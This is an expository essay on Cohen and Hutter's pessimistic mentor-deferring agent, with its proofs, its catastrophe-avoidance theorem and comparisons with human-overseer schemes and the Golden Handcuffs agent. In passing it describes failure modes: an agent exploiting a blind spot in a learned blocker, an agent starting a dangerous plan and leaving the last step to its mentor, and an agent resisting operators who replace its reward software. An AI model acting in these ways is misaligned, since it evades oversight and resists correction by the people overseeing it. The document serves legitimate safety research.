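Cohen and Hutter's performance results assume that the agent's priors give positive weight to the true environment $\mu$ and to the mentor's real policy $\pi^m$. A policy can depend on the whole history, so a mentor who learns or grows tired can still fit the second assumption. But the formalism gives the mentor no information beyond the agent's own history, so a human who sees something the agent's camera misses doesn't strictly fit. The results don't require the environment to be free of traps.

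The first result concerns prediction. The *total variation distance* between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event in the future, however distant. This is a demanding measure. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time differ by only 0.01 on the next toss, but their total variation distance is 1, because the long-run share of heads tells them apart with certainty. The *merging lemma* establishes that, for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, even the worst model in the plausible set gets arbitrarily close to the truth by this measure:

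$$\max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} d\big(P^{\pi}_{\nu},\, P^{\pi}_{\mu} \,\big|\, h_{<t}\big) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

where $\pi$ is the way the agent really behaves, deferrals included, and $P^{\pi}_{\nu}$ gives the probabilities of future events under that policy in model $\nu$.

The proof starts from Hutter's earlier theorem that each model either merges with the truth or loses all of its posterior in the limit. This would be enough if there were finitely many models, but with infinitely many, the posterior might keep moving to new models that are each wrong in a new way. Every model's posterior would then go to 0 without the plausible set as a whole ever becoming accurate.

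Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the limits of the posteriors sum to 1. If the sum were smaller, some fixed share of the posterior would keep returning to models whose combined prior weight is arbitrarily small. Those models would have to outpredict the truth by an enormous factor infinitely often. But the probability that a rival outpredicts the truth by a factor of $c$ infinitely often is at most $1/c$, a lemma Cohen and Hutter could not find in the literature. It follows that all the plausible models eventually come from one finite set. Each model in that set merges with the truth, so the worst of them does too.

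The lemma covers only what happens under the agent's actual behavior. Two models that disagree about a cliff count as merged if neither the agent nor the mentor ever goes near it. Deferring widens the range of behavior that the models have to predict correctly. Suppose that, for three steps in a row, the agent's behavior gives each action at least a tenth of the probability that the mentor would give it. If two models disagreed by 0.2 about the results of the mentor's next three actions, they would also disagree by at least $0.1^3 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$ about the agent's own future. This can't keep happening, because disagreement about the agent's own future shrinks to zero. So if the agent keeps deferring often enough, the plausible models must eventually predict the results of the mentor's actions correctly too.

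### Catching up with the mentor

The main theorem covers any combination of a world-model $\nu$ and a mentor-model $\pi$ that the evidence never rules out, meaning that the product of their posteriors doesn't sink to 0. For every such pair, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big(V^{\pi^\beta}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\Big) \ge 0$$

The pessimistic policy's true value may fall below the value given by the pair, but for any given $\varepsilon$, the shortfall eventually stays smaller than $\varepsilon$. The true world and the true mentor form such a pair, because with probability 1 the posterior of the truth does not go to zero. So in the limit, the pessimistic policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.

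Cohen and Hutter prove the theorem by contradiction. The argument is easiest to follow for the true pair. Suppose the mentor's value exceeds the pessimistic policy's by more than $7\varepsilon$ at infinitely many steps.

The agent acts for itself at least a fixed share of the time, so its plausible models eventually predict the results of its own policy well, and $Y$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's true value. From then on, whenever the mentor has the supposed advantage and the agent draws the true pair, $X$ exceeds $Y$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore defers with at least some fixed positive probability at each of these steps. It repeatedly sees what follows a single action by the mentor, and its plausible models eventually predict that correctly too.

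A hybrid plan lets the mentor act for one step and then returns to the pessimistic policy. The plausible models evaluate this plan almost correctly. If the mentor's advantage came from that first action, the hybrid would have a higher pessimistic value than the pessimistic policy. This is impossible, because the agent chose the pessimistic policy to maximize pessimistic value. The advantage must therefore come from later steps.

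In that case, with positive probability, the mentor still has an advantage of at least $2\varepsilon$ after its first action, so the agent may well defer a second time. Over infinitely many opportunities, the agent sees the mentor take two consecutive actions infinitely often, and its models learn what those actions lead to. The same comparison then shows that the advantage must come from after the second action. Repeating the argument shows that it must come from after the third action, the fourth, and so on.

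But rewards more than $k$ steps away can add at most $\gamma^k$ to any value. The supposed advantage could hold in every round of the argument only if $3\varepsilon$ were no larger than $\gamma^k$ for every $k$. That fails for large enough $k$, so the advantage can't exist. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, it fails at $k = 34$, because $0.9^{34}$ is about 0.028 and $3\varepsilon$ is 0.03.

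The theorem also implies that the probability of deferring goes to 0. A finite number of pairs eventually hold almost all of the joint posterior. For each of them, $X$ eventually exceeds $Y$ by a negligible amount, if at all, and $Z$ is very unlikely to be smaller than a negligible amount. The agent may still never stop deferring. In the example with the shrinking difference of $1/t$, the chance of deferring goes to 0, but the expected number of deferrals grows without limit, though extremely slowly.

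Matching the mentor is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. At each step, the theorem compares the agent with a mentor who takes over *from the agent's present history*. If the agent has already wrecked its surroundings, the mentor could not do much with them either, so the agent still matches the mentor. Asymptotic optimality has the same weakness. The theorem doesn't establish that the agent does as well as if the mentor had been in charge from the beginning. That would also require some assurance that the agent avoids irreversible damage when it acts for itself.

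### How long it takes

These results guarantee that the agent eventually catches up with the mentor, but they give no bound on how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that finite bounds would be better. To their knowledge, nobody had found any for performance in general environments, where traps make ordinary regret bounds impossible.

Learning could be slow, for one reason, because the agent decides at every step whether to defer, so it sees the mentor carry out a long course of action only if it defers many times in a row. Suppose the mentor knows how to grow a crop, which takes ten consecutive steps, and any lapse ruins the crop. If the agent defers with a probability of 15 per cent at each step, it will let the mentor finish about once in 170 million attempts.

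The minimum guaranteed by the proof is far smaller. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ again, and the posteriors of the true world and the true mentor never fall below 1/2, the proof guarantees only a 1 in 800 chance of deferring at each relevant step. The chance of 34 deferrals in a row could then be as low as $2 \times 10^{-99}$. A real agent might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

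More pessimistic agents probably wait longer before acting. Michael Cohen wrote in his blog post announcing the agent that they would need more observations first.

The demanding form of the merging lemma adds another difficulty because it requires the models' predictions to agree over the whole infinite future. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, when an agent uses a Solomonoff prior, its confidence in a claim such as "all future rewards will be non-negative" can grow more slowly than any computable function. They still prove a rate for their own agent, which hands control to the mentor for whole stretches at a time. Rates also exist for simpler worlds, such as Markov decision processes with finitely many candidate models.

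### A mentor who flips a coin

An agent that is guaranteed to match its mentor might do so by copying it. Cohen and Hutter wondered whether this would happen as $\beta$ approaches 1, and found a counterexample. In it, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, heads and tails. Heads always earns a reward of 1 and tails 1/2, so the mentor's value is 3/4. Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic agent will choose heads more than half of the time in the long run, whatever its $\beta$.

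The proof uses the fact that the agent has to match the mentor's value at *every* late step, including the steps at which it is about to choose tails. The agent itself doesn't randomise, and it eventually almost never defers, so its future is practically a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose it simply alternated. Just before a tails, its rewards would be 1/2, 1, 1/2, 1 and so on, and the value of this sequence is

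$$\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

which is below 3/4 for every $\gamma$ below 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is about 0.737. The lower reward comes first and counts for more, so an equal number of heads afterwards can't make up for it. To stay at 3/4, the agent has to follow each tails with a run in which heads are in the majority.

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the run can be up to 48 steps long, and the proof guarantees that heads make up at least $1/2 + 1/96$, or about 51 per cent, of the agent's choices in the long run. That share gives an average reward of 0.755 per step, compared with 0.75 for the mentor. The agent could choose heads every time in this example, but the theorem guarantees only this small improvement.

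Even a share of 51 per cent is enough to tell the agent from the mentor. Suppose an observer starts out undecided between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time. If the mentor makes every choice, the observer has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure that the coin is biased. If heads comes up 51 per cent of the time, the observer becomes that sure after about 23,000 choices. The agent can therefore cause something that its mentor would almost certainly never cause. Raising the pessimism level $\beta$ doesn't prevent this, because $\beta$ controls how cautious the agent is rather than how closely it resembles the mentor.

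The divergence in this example is harmless, and Cohen and Hutter suggest that it might be welcome. The case is very easy, because the mentor repeatedly demonstrates the better action but often doesn't choose it. The example is no evidence that the agent could discover a good action that the mentor never takes.

### Acting safely and recognising danger

In many schemes for safe learning, the human instead watches the agent and steps in when something is about to go wrong. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. A human watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the human blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over the blocking.

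This oversight prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, whereas agents without it caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, it cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The agent could still earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. After 16 million frames, an agent with an early version of the blocking network learned to get itself killed in the top right corner of the screen, where the network failed to recognise danger.

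Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that an overseer can prevent with a last-moment correction. The overseer needed no skill at the games, but did have to recognize each catastrophe before it happened. Other failures cannot be prevented so late. When a player loses a point in Pong, the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would need to understand the game much better to catch it.

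Cohen and Hutter rely instead on the mentor's ability to act safely. A human may fail to recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, but may still be very unlikely to carry it out. Ebtekar and Cohen make the same point about their own mentors, who only have to know *a* safe action. For example, a cautious mushroom picker can feed herself safely for years on the three species she knows. To supervise a stranger who picks whatever he finds, she has to be able to recognise any poisonous species in the forest before he eats it.

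The two arrangements also make different demands on the human's time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours of oversight by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the network needs as examples. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. There were only 166 observations per catastrophe because the first agent attempted catastrophes often. An agent that already avoided most of them would have produced only one example in about 100,000 observations, so collecting the same amount of training data would have taken 110 days. A safer agent therefore takes more human time to supervise in this way. Cohen and Hutter's mentor has less and less to do as the agent improves, but must remain available indefinitely.

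According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that train robots with human help generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot and decide when to intervene. The system it describes instead gives these decisions to a learned intervention agent and keeps human takeover as a backup.

The mentor's job is harder than that of Saunders and colleagues' overseer. The overseer could be a poor player, but the performance that the theorem guarantees depends on the mentor's skill, so it guarantees very little when the mentor is safe but incompetent. The mentor also has to act safely from whatever situation the agent has created, even if the mentor would never have entered it.

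The agent has to defer at the right times, because Cohen and Hutter's mentor acts only when it does. Unlike an overseer who can interrupt at any time, the mentor can't prevent a catastrophe that the agent causes between deferrals. Saunders and colleagues considered letting an algorithm call the human only when necessary, and noted that such an algorithm must never miss a novel catastrophe. The random comparison of $X$ with $Y + Z$ can't guarantee this, since the agent may stay in charge even when the mentor has a large advantage. Any protection on the steps where the agent acts has to come from its pessimism.

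## Unprecedented events, and the guarantee against causing a catastrophe first

Cohen and Hutter prove a safety theorem about the steps when the pessimistic agent acts for itself and nobody checks its actions. For any property of histories that a program can check, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to make it true. The designers don't have to list the catastrophes they fear, and the theorem also covers some that they could not define.

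### What counts as an event

An *event* $E$ is a set of histories that each end in an action. It happens at step $t$ if the history up to and including the action $a_t$ belongs to the set, and it is unprecedented until it first happens. Suppose the agent runs a biological laboratory with a two-door airlock, and its actions include commands to open and close the doors. "Both doors are now open" is an event, because a program can determine from the commands in the history whether it is true.

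An event happens as soon as someone acts, before the result is visible, so an event meant to protect against a catastrophe has to identify the action that causes the catastrophe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition and gives the example of an action that will probably result in an email to the White House. In that case, the checking program has to work out the action's likely effect from the history.

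Whether an event is unprecedented depends only on the agent's own history. An airlock accident is unprecedented for a newly started agent even if other laboratories have had one.

The theorem also limits how long the check may take. The designers choose limits on time and memory, such as "any polynomial in $t$", and the agent's class $\mathcal{M}$ consists of all world-models that a program can simulate within those limits. The true environment must be one of them. The check for $E$ must be faster than the simulation by a factor of $t$, because the proof uses a world-model that repeats the check at every step. For example, if simulating the first $t$ steps may take time of order $t^3$, checking a history of length $t$ may take time of order $t^2$. When the limit is any polynomial, the factor of $t$ makes no difference.

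### The theorem

For every event $E$ that a program can check within these limits,

$$P^{\pi^\beta_Z}_{\mu}\Big[\text{for all } t:\ \text{if } E \text{ has not happened before } t, \text{ then } h_{<t}a_t \notin E \text{ or } q_t = 1\Big] \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that, over its whole lifetime, the agent never makes $E$ happen for the first time unless the mentor chose the action. The symbols have the following meanings:

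- $P^{\pi^\beta_Z}_{\mu}$ gives probabilities when the agent acts in the true environment $\mu$ with pessimism level $\beta$, deferrals included.
- $h_{<t}a_t$ is the history followed by the newest action, and $q_t = 1$ means that the agent deferred at step $t$.
- $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment.
- $c_E$ is the ratio $w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$, where $\mu_E$ is a world-model that predicts disaster after $E$. It is always greater than 0.

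The denominator $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is therefore $w(\mu_E)$, the prior weight of this *doomsday model*. If this weight is 0.1 and $\beta = 0.99$, the agent respects the precedent with a probability of at least $1 - 0.01/0.1$, or 90 per cent. With $\beta = 0.999$, the lower bound rises to 99 per cent. If $\beta$ is 0.9 or lower, the bound is zero or negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

For any event, the designers can bring the probability that the guarantee holds as close to 1 as they like by raising $\beta$. They don't need to define the event, but they do need some assurance that $w(\mu_E)$ is at least a certain value. If they can also trust the mentor never to cause the event, it will probably never happen.

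### The doomsday model

The doomsday model copies the true environment until $E$ happens and predicts a reward of 0 forever afterwards:

$$\mu_E(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \mu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) \ \text{ if } E \text{ has not happened}, \qquad \mu_E(r_t = 0 \mid h_{<t}a_t) = 1 \ \text{ if it has}$$

In the laboratory, $\mu_E$ agrees with $\mu$ about everything as long as at least one door of the airlock has always been shut.

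A program can implement this model by simulating the true environment and checking for $E$ at every step. The simulation stays within some permitted time limit $f(t)$, and the $t$ checks take at most $f'(t)/t$ each, for another permitted limit $f'$, so the total is at most $f(t) + f'(t)$. Cohen and Hutter assume that the sum of two permitted limits is also permitted, so $\mu_E$ already belongs to the agent's class $\mathcal{M}$ and has a positive prior weight. With a prior that favours short programs, $c_E$ is about one in a million if the check adds 20 bits to the program.

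The doomsday model makes a pessimist stay away, whereas the possible rewards in the world behind the "Try Everything" lemma kept an asymptotically optimal agent exploring.

Safe experience can't rule this model out, because $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ give the same probability to everything the agent observes until $E$ happens. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor at every step, so their ratio stays constant:

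$$w(\mu_E \mid h_{<t}) = c_E\, w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$$

A million uneventful days in the laboratory do not change this ratio. However, both posteriors can fall together if some other model happens to predict the observations better than the true model does.

### How far the truth's posterior can fall

Let $x$ be the next observation and reward. The true environment gives it probability $\mu(x)$, and $\xi(x)$ is the average probability that the agent's models give it, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies the truth's posterior by $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$, so it multiplies the inverse, $1/w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$, by $\xi(x)/\mu(x)$. Since $x$ comes from the true environment, the average factor is

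$$\sum_x \mu(x)\cdot\frac{\xi(x)}{\mu(x)} = \sum_x \xi(x) = 1$$

The inverse posterior may rise or fall, but its expected value at the next step always equals its current value, which makes it a *martingale*.

The lever pays out with probability 2/3 according to one model and 1/3 according to another, and the two models have equal priors. The first model's inverse posterior starts at 2. It falls to 1.5 if the lever pays out and rises to 3 if it doesn't. If the first model is true, the average is $\frac23 \times 1.5 + \frac13 \times 3 = 2$.

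Under Doob's martingale inequality, a martingale that never goes below 0 has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever reaching $c$ times its starting value. Cohen and Hutter explain this with an investor who buys a share in the martingale and sells it only if its price rises by a factor of $c$. If the chance of such a rise were higher than $1/c$, the investor could expect to profit from a fair game.

The truth's posterior therefore has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever falling to $1/c$ of its prior weight, whatever policy chooses the actions. (The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues designed relies on the same result.)

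### Why the agent doesn't cause the event

Suppose $E$ has not happened and the doomsday model's posterior is greater than $1-\beta$. The other models' posteriors then sum to less than $\beta$, so the agent can't complete its plausible set without the doomsday model.

If a policy's next action would make $E$ happen, its value in the doomsday model is 0, so its pessimistic value is also 0. If some other policy has a pessimistic value above 0, the agent prefers that one. If no policy does, the zero condition holds and the agent defers to the mentor. The agent doesn't cause $E$ itself in either case.

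The agent can therefore be the first to cause $E$ only if the doomsday model's posterior has fallen to $1-\beta$ or lower. Because the ratio of the two posteriors is constant, the true model's posterior must then have fallen to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or lower. By Doob's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$, which is the bound in the theorem.

In the numerical example, suppose that $w(\mu) = 0.5$ and $w(\mu_E) = 0.1$, so $c_E = 0.2$. With $\beta = 0.99$, the doomsday model is sure to stay in the plausible set while its posterior is above 0.01. Its posterior stays above 0.01 as long as the truth's posterior is above 0.05, a tenth of its starting value. The truth's posterior has at most a one in ten chance of ever falling that far.

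The one-in-ten risk is that the guarantee fails to hold, not that a catastrophe happens. Even without the doomsday model, the agent will avoid $E$ if some other plausible model assigns a low value to causing it.

The proof depends on the agent choosing only among deterministic policies. A policy that opened the second airlock door with 1 per cent probability would still have a positive value in the doomsday model, because it would avoid the disaster 99 times out of 100. An agent that could randomise might therefore choose such a policy.

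The agent also rejects only the action that would complete the event. A plan that would cause $E$ three steps from now still earns three steps of reward in the doomsday model, so its pessimistic value can be positive. The agent may therefore start the plan, although it will refuse the last step.

Unlike the performance results, the theorem applies from the first step. The proof doesn't use the floor on rewards or any assumption about the mentor's policy. It does assume that $\mathcal{M}$ contains the doomsday model, which may not hold for an agent that someone could build.

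The bound also weakens as $w(\mu)$ shrinks. Ebtekar and Cohen call it looser than their own because it depends on the complexity of the true environment. Cohen and Hutter consider this less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor could take the first $N$ actions and the resulting posterior could serve as the prior. They think this could make $w(\mu)$ quite large in practice.

This would help against models that mispredict what happens while the mentor is in charge. But any wrong model that assigns those steps the same probabilities as the true model $\mu$ keeps its weight relative to $\mu$. If such models start with nine times $\mu$'s weight in total, $w(\mu)$ can't rise above 1/10, however long the mentor stays in charge. The head start also leaves $c_E$ unchanged.

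### Actions the mentor would never take

Cohen and Hutter derive two corollaries. For the first, they let $E$ be the event that someone takes an action the mentor would never take:

$$E = \{\,h_{<t}a_t : \pi^m(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = 0\,\}$$

The mentor can't cause this event, by definition. The theorem shows that the agent is unlikely to be the first to cause it. So if a program can check for the event within the limits, the probability that it ever happens goes to 0 as $\beta$ approaches 1.

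"Never" here means with probability exactly 0. A tired human might do almost anything with some tiny probability, and if so, the corollary rules out almost nothing.

The theorem also covers a more forgiving version, in which $E$ happens when someone takes an action that the mentor would take with probability below one in a million. The mentor can now cause $E$ by accident, but this is unlikely unless the agent defers very often. If there are 10 possible actions and the agent defers 1,000 times, the probability that the mentor causes $E$ is at most $1{,}000 \times 10 \times 10^{-6}$, or 1 per cent.

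Both versions need a program that can determine which actions the mentor avoids. For a human mentor, this program might be very long, which would make $c_E$ correspondingly small.

### Unprecedented events as a means to reward

The second corollary is about agents that gain power or resources to get reward. Cohen and Hutter call an event *possibly instrumentally useful* if a policy could cause it at some later point and still have a positive value at that point. They prove that an unprecedented event is not useful in this sense, with at least the probability given by the theorem. As before, the proof relies on the doomsday model being in the plausible set and giving any policy that is about to cause the event a value of 0. If taking over the laboratory's budget would be unprecedented, the agent gets no pessimistic value from doing it, however much equipment the money could buy.

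Cohen and Hutter call this result "fairly trivial". It also doesn't make the agent indifferent to unprecedented events. The doomsday model predicts a reward of 0 after $E$ no matter who causes it. Suppose $E$ happens when the agent's observations show that the operators have replaced the software that records its rewards. The agent may then have a reason to prevent the replacement, as long as it can do so without setting a precedent.

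### Harm that the history doesn't reveal

The theorem implies that a catastrophe will probably never happen only if the catastrophe is a checkable property of the history, it is unprecedented, its doomsday model has enough weight for the chosen $\beta$, and the mentor never causes it. Some catastrophes do not meet all of these conditions.

Suppose the laboratory's exhaust filter has a tear that no sensor can detect, and running the fan releases a pathogen. The history would be the same if the filter were intact. This means "a pathogen has escaped" is not a set of histories, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

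The closest qualifying event would be "given the history, this action has more than a 1 per cent chance of releasing a pathogen". If a program can estimate that chance, for example from the age of the filter, the theorem applies. But the agent may still take actions with a 0.9 per cent risk, and a hundred of them would carry about a 60 per cent chance of at least one release. A different event could cover the accumulated risk, but it would have its own doomsday model and $c_E$.

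Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by treating harm as a separate variable. Each of their theories gives a probability of harm in addition to its predictions about the data, so the data don't have to show whether harm occurred. Something else then has to specify what counts as harm. They mention that a language model could do this, though perhaps unreliably.

Harm that the history reveals only later is less of a problem. Suppose the first people fall ill ten days after the release. The event "illness has now appeared in the observations" happens too late to be useful. Once illness has been observed, every possible action completes the event. The agent then defers, but the pathogen is already out.

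"This action will probably cause an illness later" is also an event, and it happens at the moment of release. Cohen and Hutter are therefore right that the theorem covers catastrophes that people can't recognise immediately. However, predicting an illness takes more computation than reading a report of one, so checking for the predicted illness may exceed the time limit even if checking for a reported one doesn't.

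### Dangerous combinations of familiar steps

The theorem also covers events brought about by a series of routine actions, because an event is a property of the whole history. Opening an airlock's inner door is routine, and so is opening its outer door, so a filter that compared each action with a list of earlier ones would allow both. But "both doors are now open" is unprecedented even if each command has thousands of precedents, so all the premises about the event hold. The same is true of harm that accumulates. The total catch that makes a lake's fish stock collapse is unprecedented even if every day's catch has a precedent.

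The guarantee's weak point is the mentor. The agent may take every step toward a catastrophe except the last and then defer, which puts the mentor in a situation it would never have created. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that mentors inherit the consequences of others' earlier actions, and that researchers therefore need to study how feasible it is for a mentor never to cause a bad event.

In the example of the coin-flipping mentor, let $E$ be the event that an observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the coin is biased towards heads. With the pessimistic agent and a small enough bias, $E$ is certain to happen eventually. The safety theorem applies to $E$, since a program can easily check for it by counting heads and tails, but the theorem only guarantees that, if $\beta$ is high enough, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the agent won't be the first to cause $E$.

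Both results can be true only if, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the *mentor* makes the toss that convinces the observer. Whenever one more heads would be enough, the agent either chooses tails or defers. Choosing tails reduces its reward, so the mentor's policy looks better and the agent sometimes defers. Eventually the mentor tosses heads at such a moment. The safety theorem holds, but the mentor causes an event that it would almost certainly never have caused alone.

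The designers might hope for protection from an earlier event, such as reaching a state where the mentor would probably cause the fish stock to collapse if it took over. The theorem also covers this event if a program can check for it, but that program would have to contain a good model of the mentor, so the event's $c_E$ may be much smaller.

### After the first time

Suppose the mentor clears out every sample and then, once, opens both airlock doors to bring in a freezer. The doomsday model for "both doors are now open" predicts a reward of 0 from that moment on. The agent receives a higher reward, so the model's posterior drops to 0 and stays there. The event now has a precedent, so the theorem no longer applies to it. This is true whether the mentor opened the doors on purpose or by mistake.

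The agent may still be careful with the doors, because narrower events remain unprecedented. Two examples are "both doors are open while there are live samples in the laboratory" and "both doors are open for the second time". Each has its own doomsday model, which predicted an ordinary reward on the day of the freezer and so lost no posterior weight. These models need slightly longer programs and therefore have slightly lower priors.

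Ebtekar and Cohen worked out how this affects their own agent, whose caution depends on how far its range of conceivable rewards extends below 0. Preventing the $n$th occurrence of an event requires that range to extend roughly $n \log_2^2(n+1)$ times as far as preventing the first, because the program that picks out the $n$th occurrence has to specify $n$. The factor is about 4,400 for the hundredth occurrence. The doomsday models of the 2020 agent lose weight at a similar rate if the prior favours short programs. Protection therefore fades gradually as precedents accumulate, instead of ending with the first one.

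### Round numbers and other harmless events

The event "the step counter has reached 1,000,000" is simple, unprecedented and easy to check, so all the premises hold, and the doomsday model predicts a reward of 0 forever once the agent reaches that step. The agent can't avoid the event, because every action at step 1,000,000 makes it happen.

If the doomsday model is in the plausible set at that point, every policy has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent defers to the mentor. The mentor takes one action, a normal reward follows, and the doomsday model leaves the plausible set. The agent has respected the precedent but made one pointless request for help.

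The later Golden Handcuffs agent also defers to its mentor when a short program can pick out the present moment, for example when the timestep is a round number. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones.

Harmless events that the agent *can* avoid are a bigger problem. For example, if nobody has ever used the laboratory's new centrifuge, the agent may keep away from it until the mentor switches it on.

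With a fixed $\beta$, the zero condition holds only finitely often, so these forced deferrals eventually end, though this may take extremely long. Cohen and colleagues prove that simple unprecedented events never run out, because the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Events of the form "this particular program, started at step 1, halts now" show why. A checker can detect such an event by running the program alongside the history. Some very short programs run for an enormous time before they halt, and no computable function of a program's length gives an upper limit on that time. So however long an agent has been running, there can still be an event with a short description that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road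 conditions despite their enormous datasets.

### Many events under one pessimism level

Every action makes some event happen for the first time, even if it is only the event that this exact history occurs, so no agent can avoid causing every unprecedented event. Under the theorem, designers can choose a high enough $\beta$ for any given event, but no single $\beta$ below 1 is high enough for all events.

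With a fixed $\beta$, the theorem's guarantee applies only to events whose doomsday models have a prior weight above $1-\beta$. Because the weights sum to 1, fewer than 100 models can qualify if $\beta = 0.99$. There may be none, since a complex true environment can have a tiny prior and its doomsday models are usually even less probable.

For the events that do qualify, the bounds don't have to be added together. Suppose five different catastrophes each have a doomsday model with a prior weight of 0.05, and $\beta$ is 0.99. The bound for each one is $0.01/0.05$, or 20 per cent. The probability that the agent is the first to cause *any* of the five is also at most 20 per cent, rather than the 100 per cent that adding the bounds would give. This is because each doomsday model's posterior is a fixed multiple of the truth's posterior until its event happens, so all five models stay in the plausible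 set together as long as the truth's posterior stays high enough. When the weights differ, the bound for the doomsday model with the smallest weight applies to the whole group.

A single event can also cover many catastrophes. "Everyone will probably be dead soon" covers every cause of extinction, and a mentor is unlikely to have set a precedent for it. However, a broad event can lose its protection through a single harmless instance. If $E$ is "a pathogen escapes or an alarm goes off", the first false alarm while the mentor is in charge ends the protection for both, unless the escape has its own doomsday model with enough weight. The extinction event avoids this problem, but a program that checks for it has to predict how an action will affect all of humanity. That may require a very long description, which would make the weight of its doomsday model correspondingly small.

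## Pessimism through a wider reward range: the Golden Handcuffs agent

A doomsday model is certain to restrain Cohen and Hutter's agent only while the model has enough weight to be in the plausible set. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen published an agent without a plausible set. It maximises ordinary expected value over all its world-models, as AIXI does, and its caution comes from the rewards those models can predict. The true rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also includes worlds with rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number the designers choose.

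### Little to gain and much to lose

In the four-model example, the familiar action has a value of 0.6 and the novel action has an average value of 0.75. Now suppose that $L = 99$ and that model D, with its posterior of 0.05, predicts a reward of −99 forever after the novel action. The expected value of the novel action becomes

$$0.60 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.10 \times 0.1 - 0.05 \times 99 = -4.2$$

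so the agent takes the familiar action. If the mentor then tries the novel action and all goes well, the evidence refutes D. The expected value rises to about 0.86, and the agent takes the novel action from then on.

Cohen and Hutter's agent with $\beta = 0.9$ ignored D, however bad an outcome D predicted. Any model, however improbable, can affect the new agent's decisions if $L$ is large enough.

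The novel action looks bad only because the familiar one gives a high reward. The agent can gain at most 0.4 by switching but can lose 99.6. If it expected a reward of −99 whatever it did, it would have nothing to lose by experimenting. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore call it the *Golden Handcuffs* agent, after pay packages too generous for an employee to leave.

The designers can get the same effect without negative numbers by letting the prior cover rewards from 0 to 1 and squeezing the true rewards into the interval from $1-\delta$ to 1. This is equivalent to setting $L = 1/\delta - 1$. For example, replacing each reward $r$ with $0.99 + 0.01r$ corresponds to $L = 99$.

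### The algorithm

The agent has one or more mentors. Each mentor $\tau$ has a fixed weight $w_\tau$, and these weights sum to 1. Unless a mentor is already in the middle of a longer turn, the agent does the following at step $t$:

1. It computes $V^*_\xi(h_{<t})$, the highest expected value that any policy has under its mixture of world-models $\xi$. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action. Ebtekar and Cohen call this condition the *safety trigger*.
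2. With probability $\eta(t)$, whether or not the trigger holds, it draws a mentor at random according to the weights and lets that mentor act for the next $H(t)$ steps. This is a *rollout*.
3. If neither happens, the optimising policy takes the action with the highest expected value.

The schedules are

$$\eta(t) = t^{-1/3}, \qquad H(t) = \frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$$

so rollouts start less and less often but last longer and longer.

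The threshold of −1 is lower than any value the agent could actually earn. A predicted value that low can only come from worlds with negative rewards, and since no reward is below $-L$, the agent must expect at least a $1/L$ share of its discounted future to bring negative rewards. This may well be the case at the start, when the agent has not yet experienced good rewards, and the mentors then act in its place.

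Ebtekar and Cohen expect small changes to the design to make little difference. One such change would be to replace the negative rewards with a single "hell" state, after which every reward is $-L$, and have the agent defer whenever hell has a substantial probability of arising soon.

### How often the safety trigger holds

If the true rewards are never negative, then whatever policy is acting,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of steps with } V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \le -1\big] \ \le\ \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

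The expected number of safety deferrals over the agent's lifetime is therefore finite. This may seem surprising, because an agent with a Solomonoff prior can only slowly become confident that *all* future rewards will be non-negative.

The trigger depends mainly on the near future, where confidence grows much faster. Suppose a model with posterior 0.1 predicts ordinary rewards until step 1,000 and $-L$ at that step. Before each of the first 1,000 steps, the agent assigns probability 0.1 to a negative reward *at some point*, and these probabilities add up to 100. But the probability of a negative reward *at the next step* is 0 until step 1,000, when it is 0.1. The reward then turns out to be normal, which refutes the model, so the next-step probabilities add up to only 0.1.

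A Solomonoff prior contains a model like this for every date, and some very short programs specify dates extremely far in the future. So the long-range worry can persist almost indefinitely, but each model can cause this kind of next-step alarm only once.

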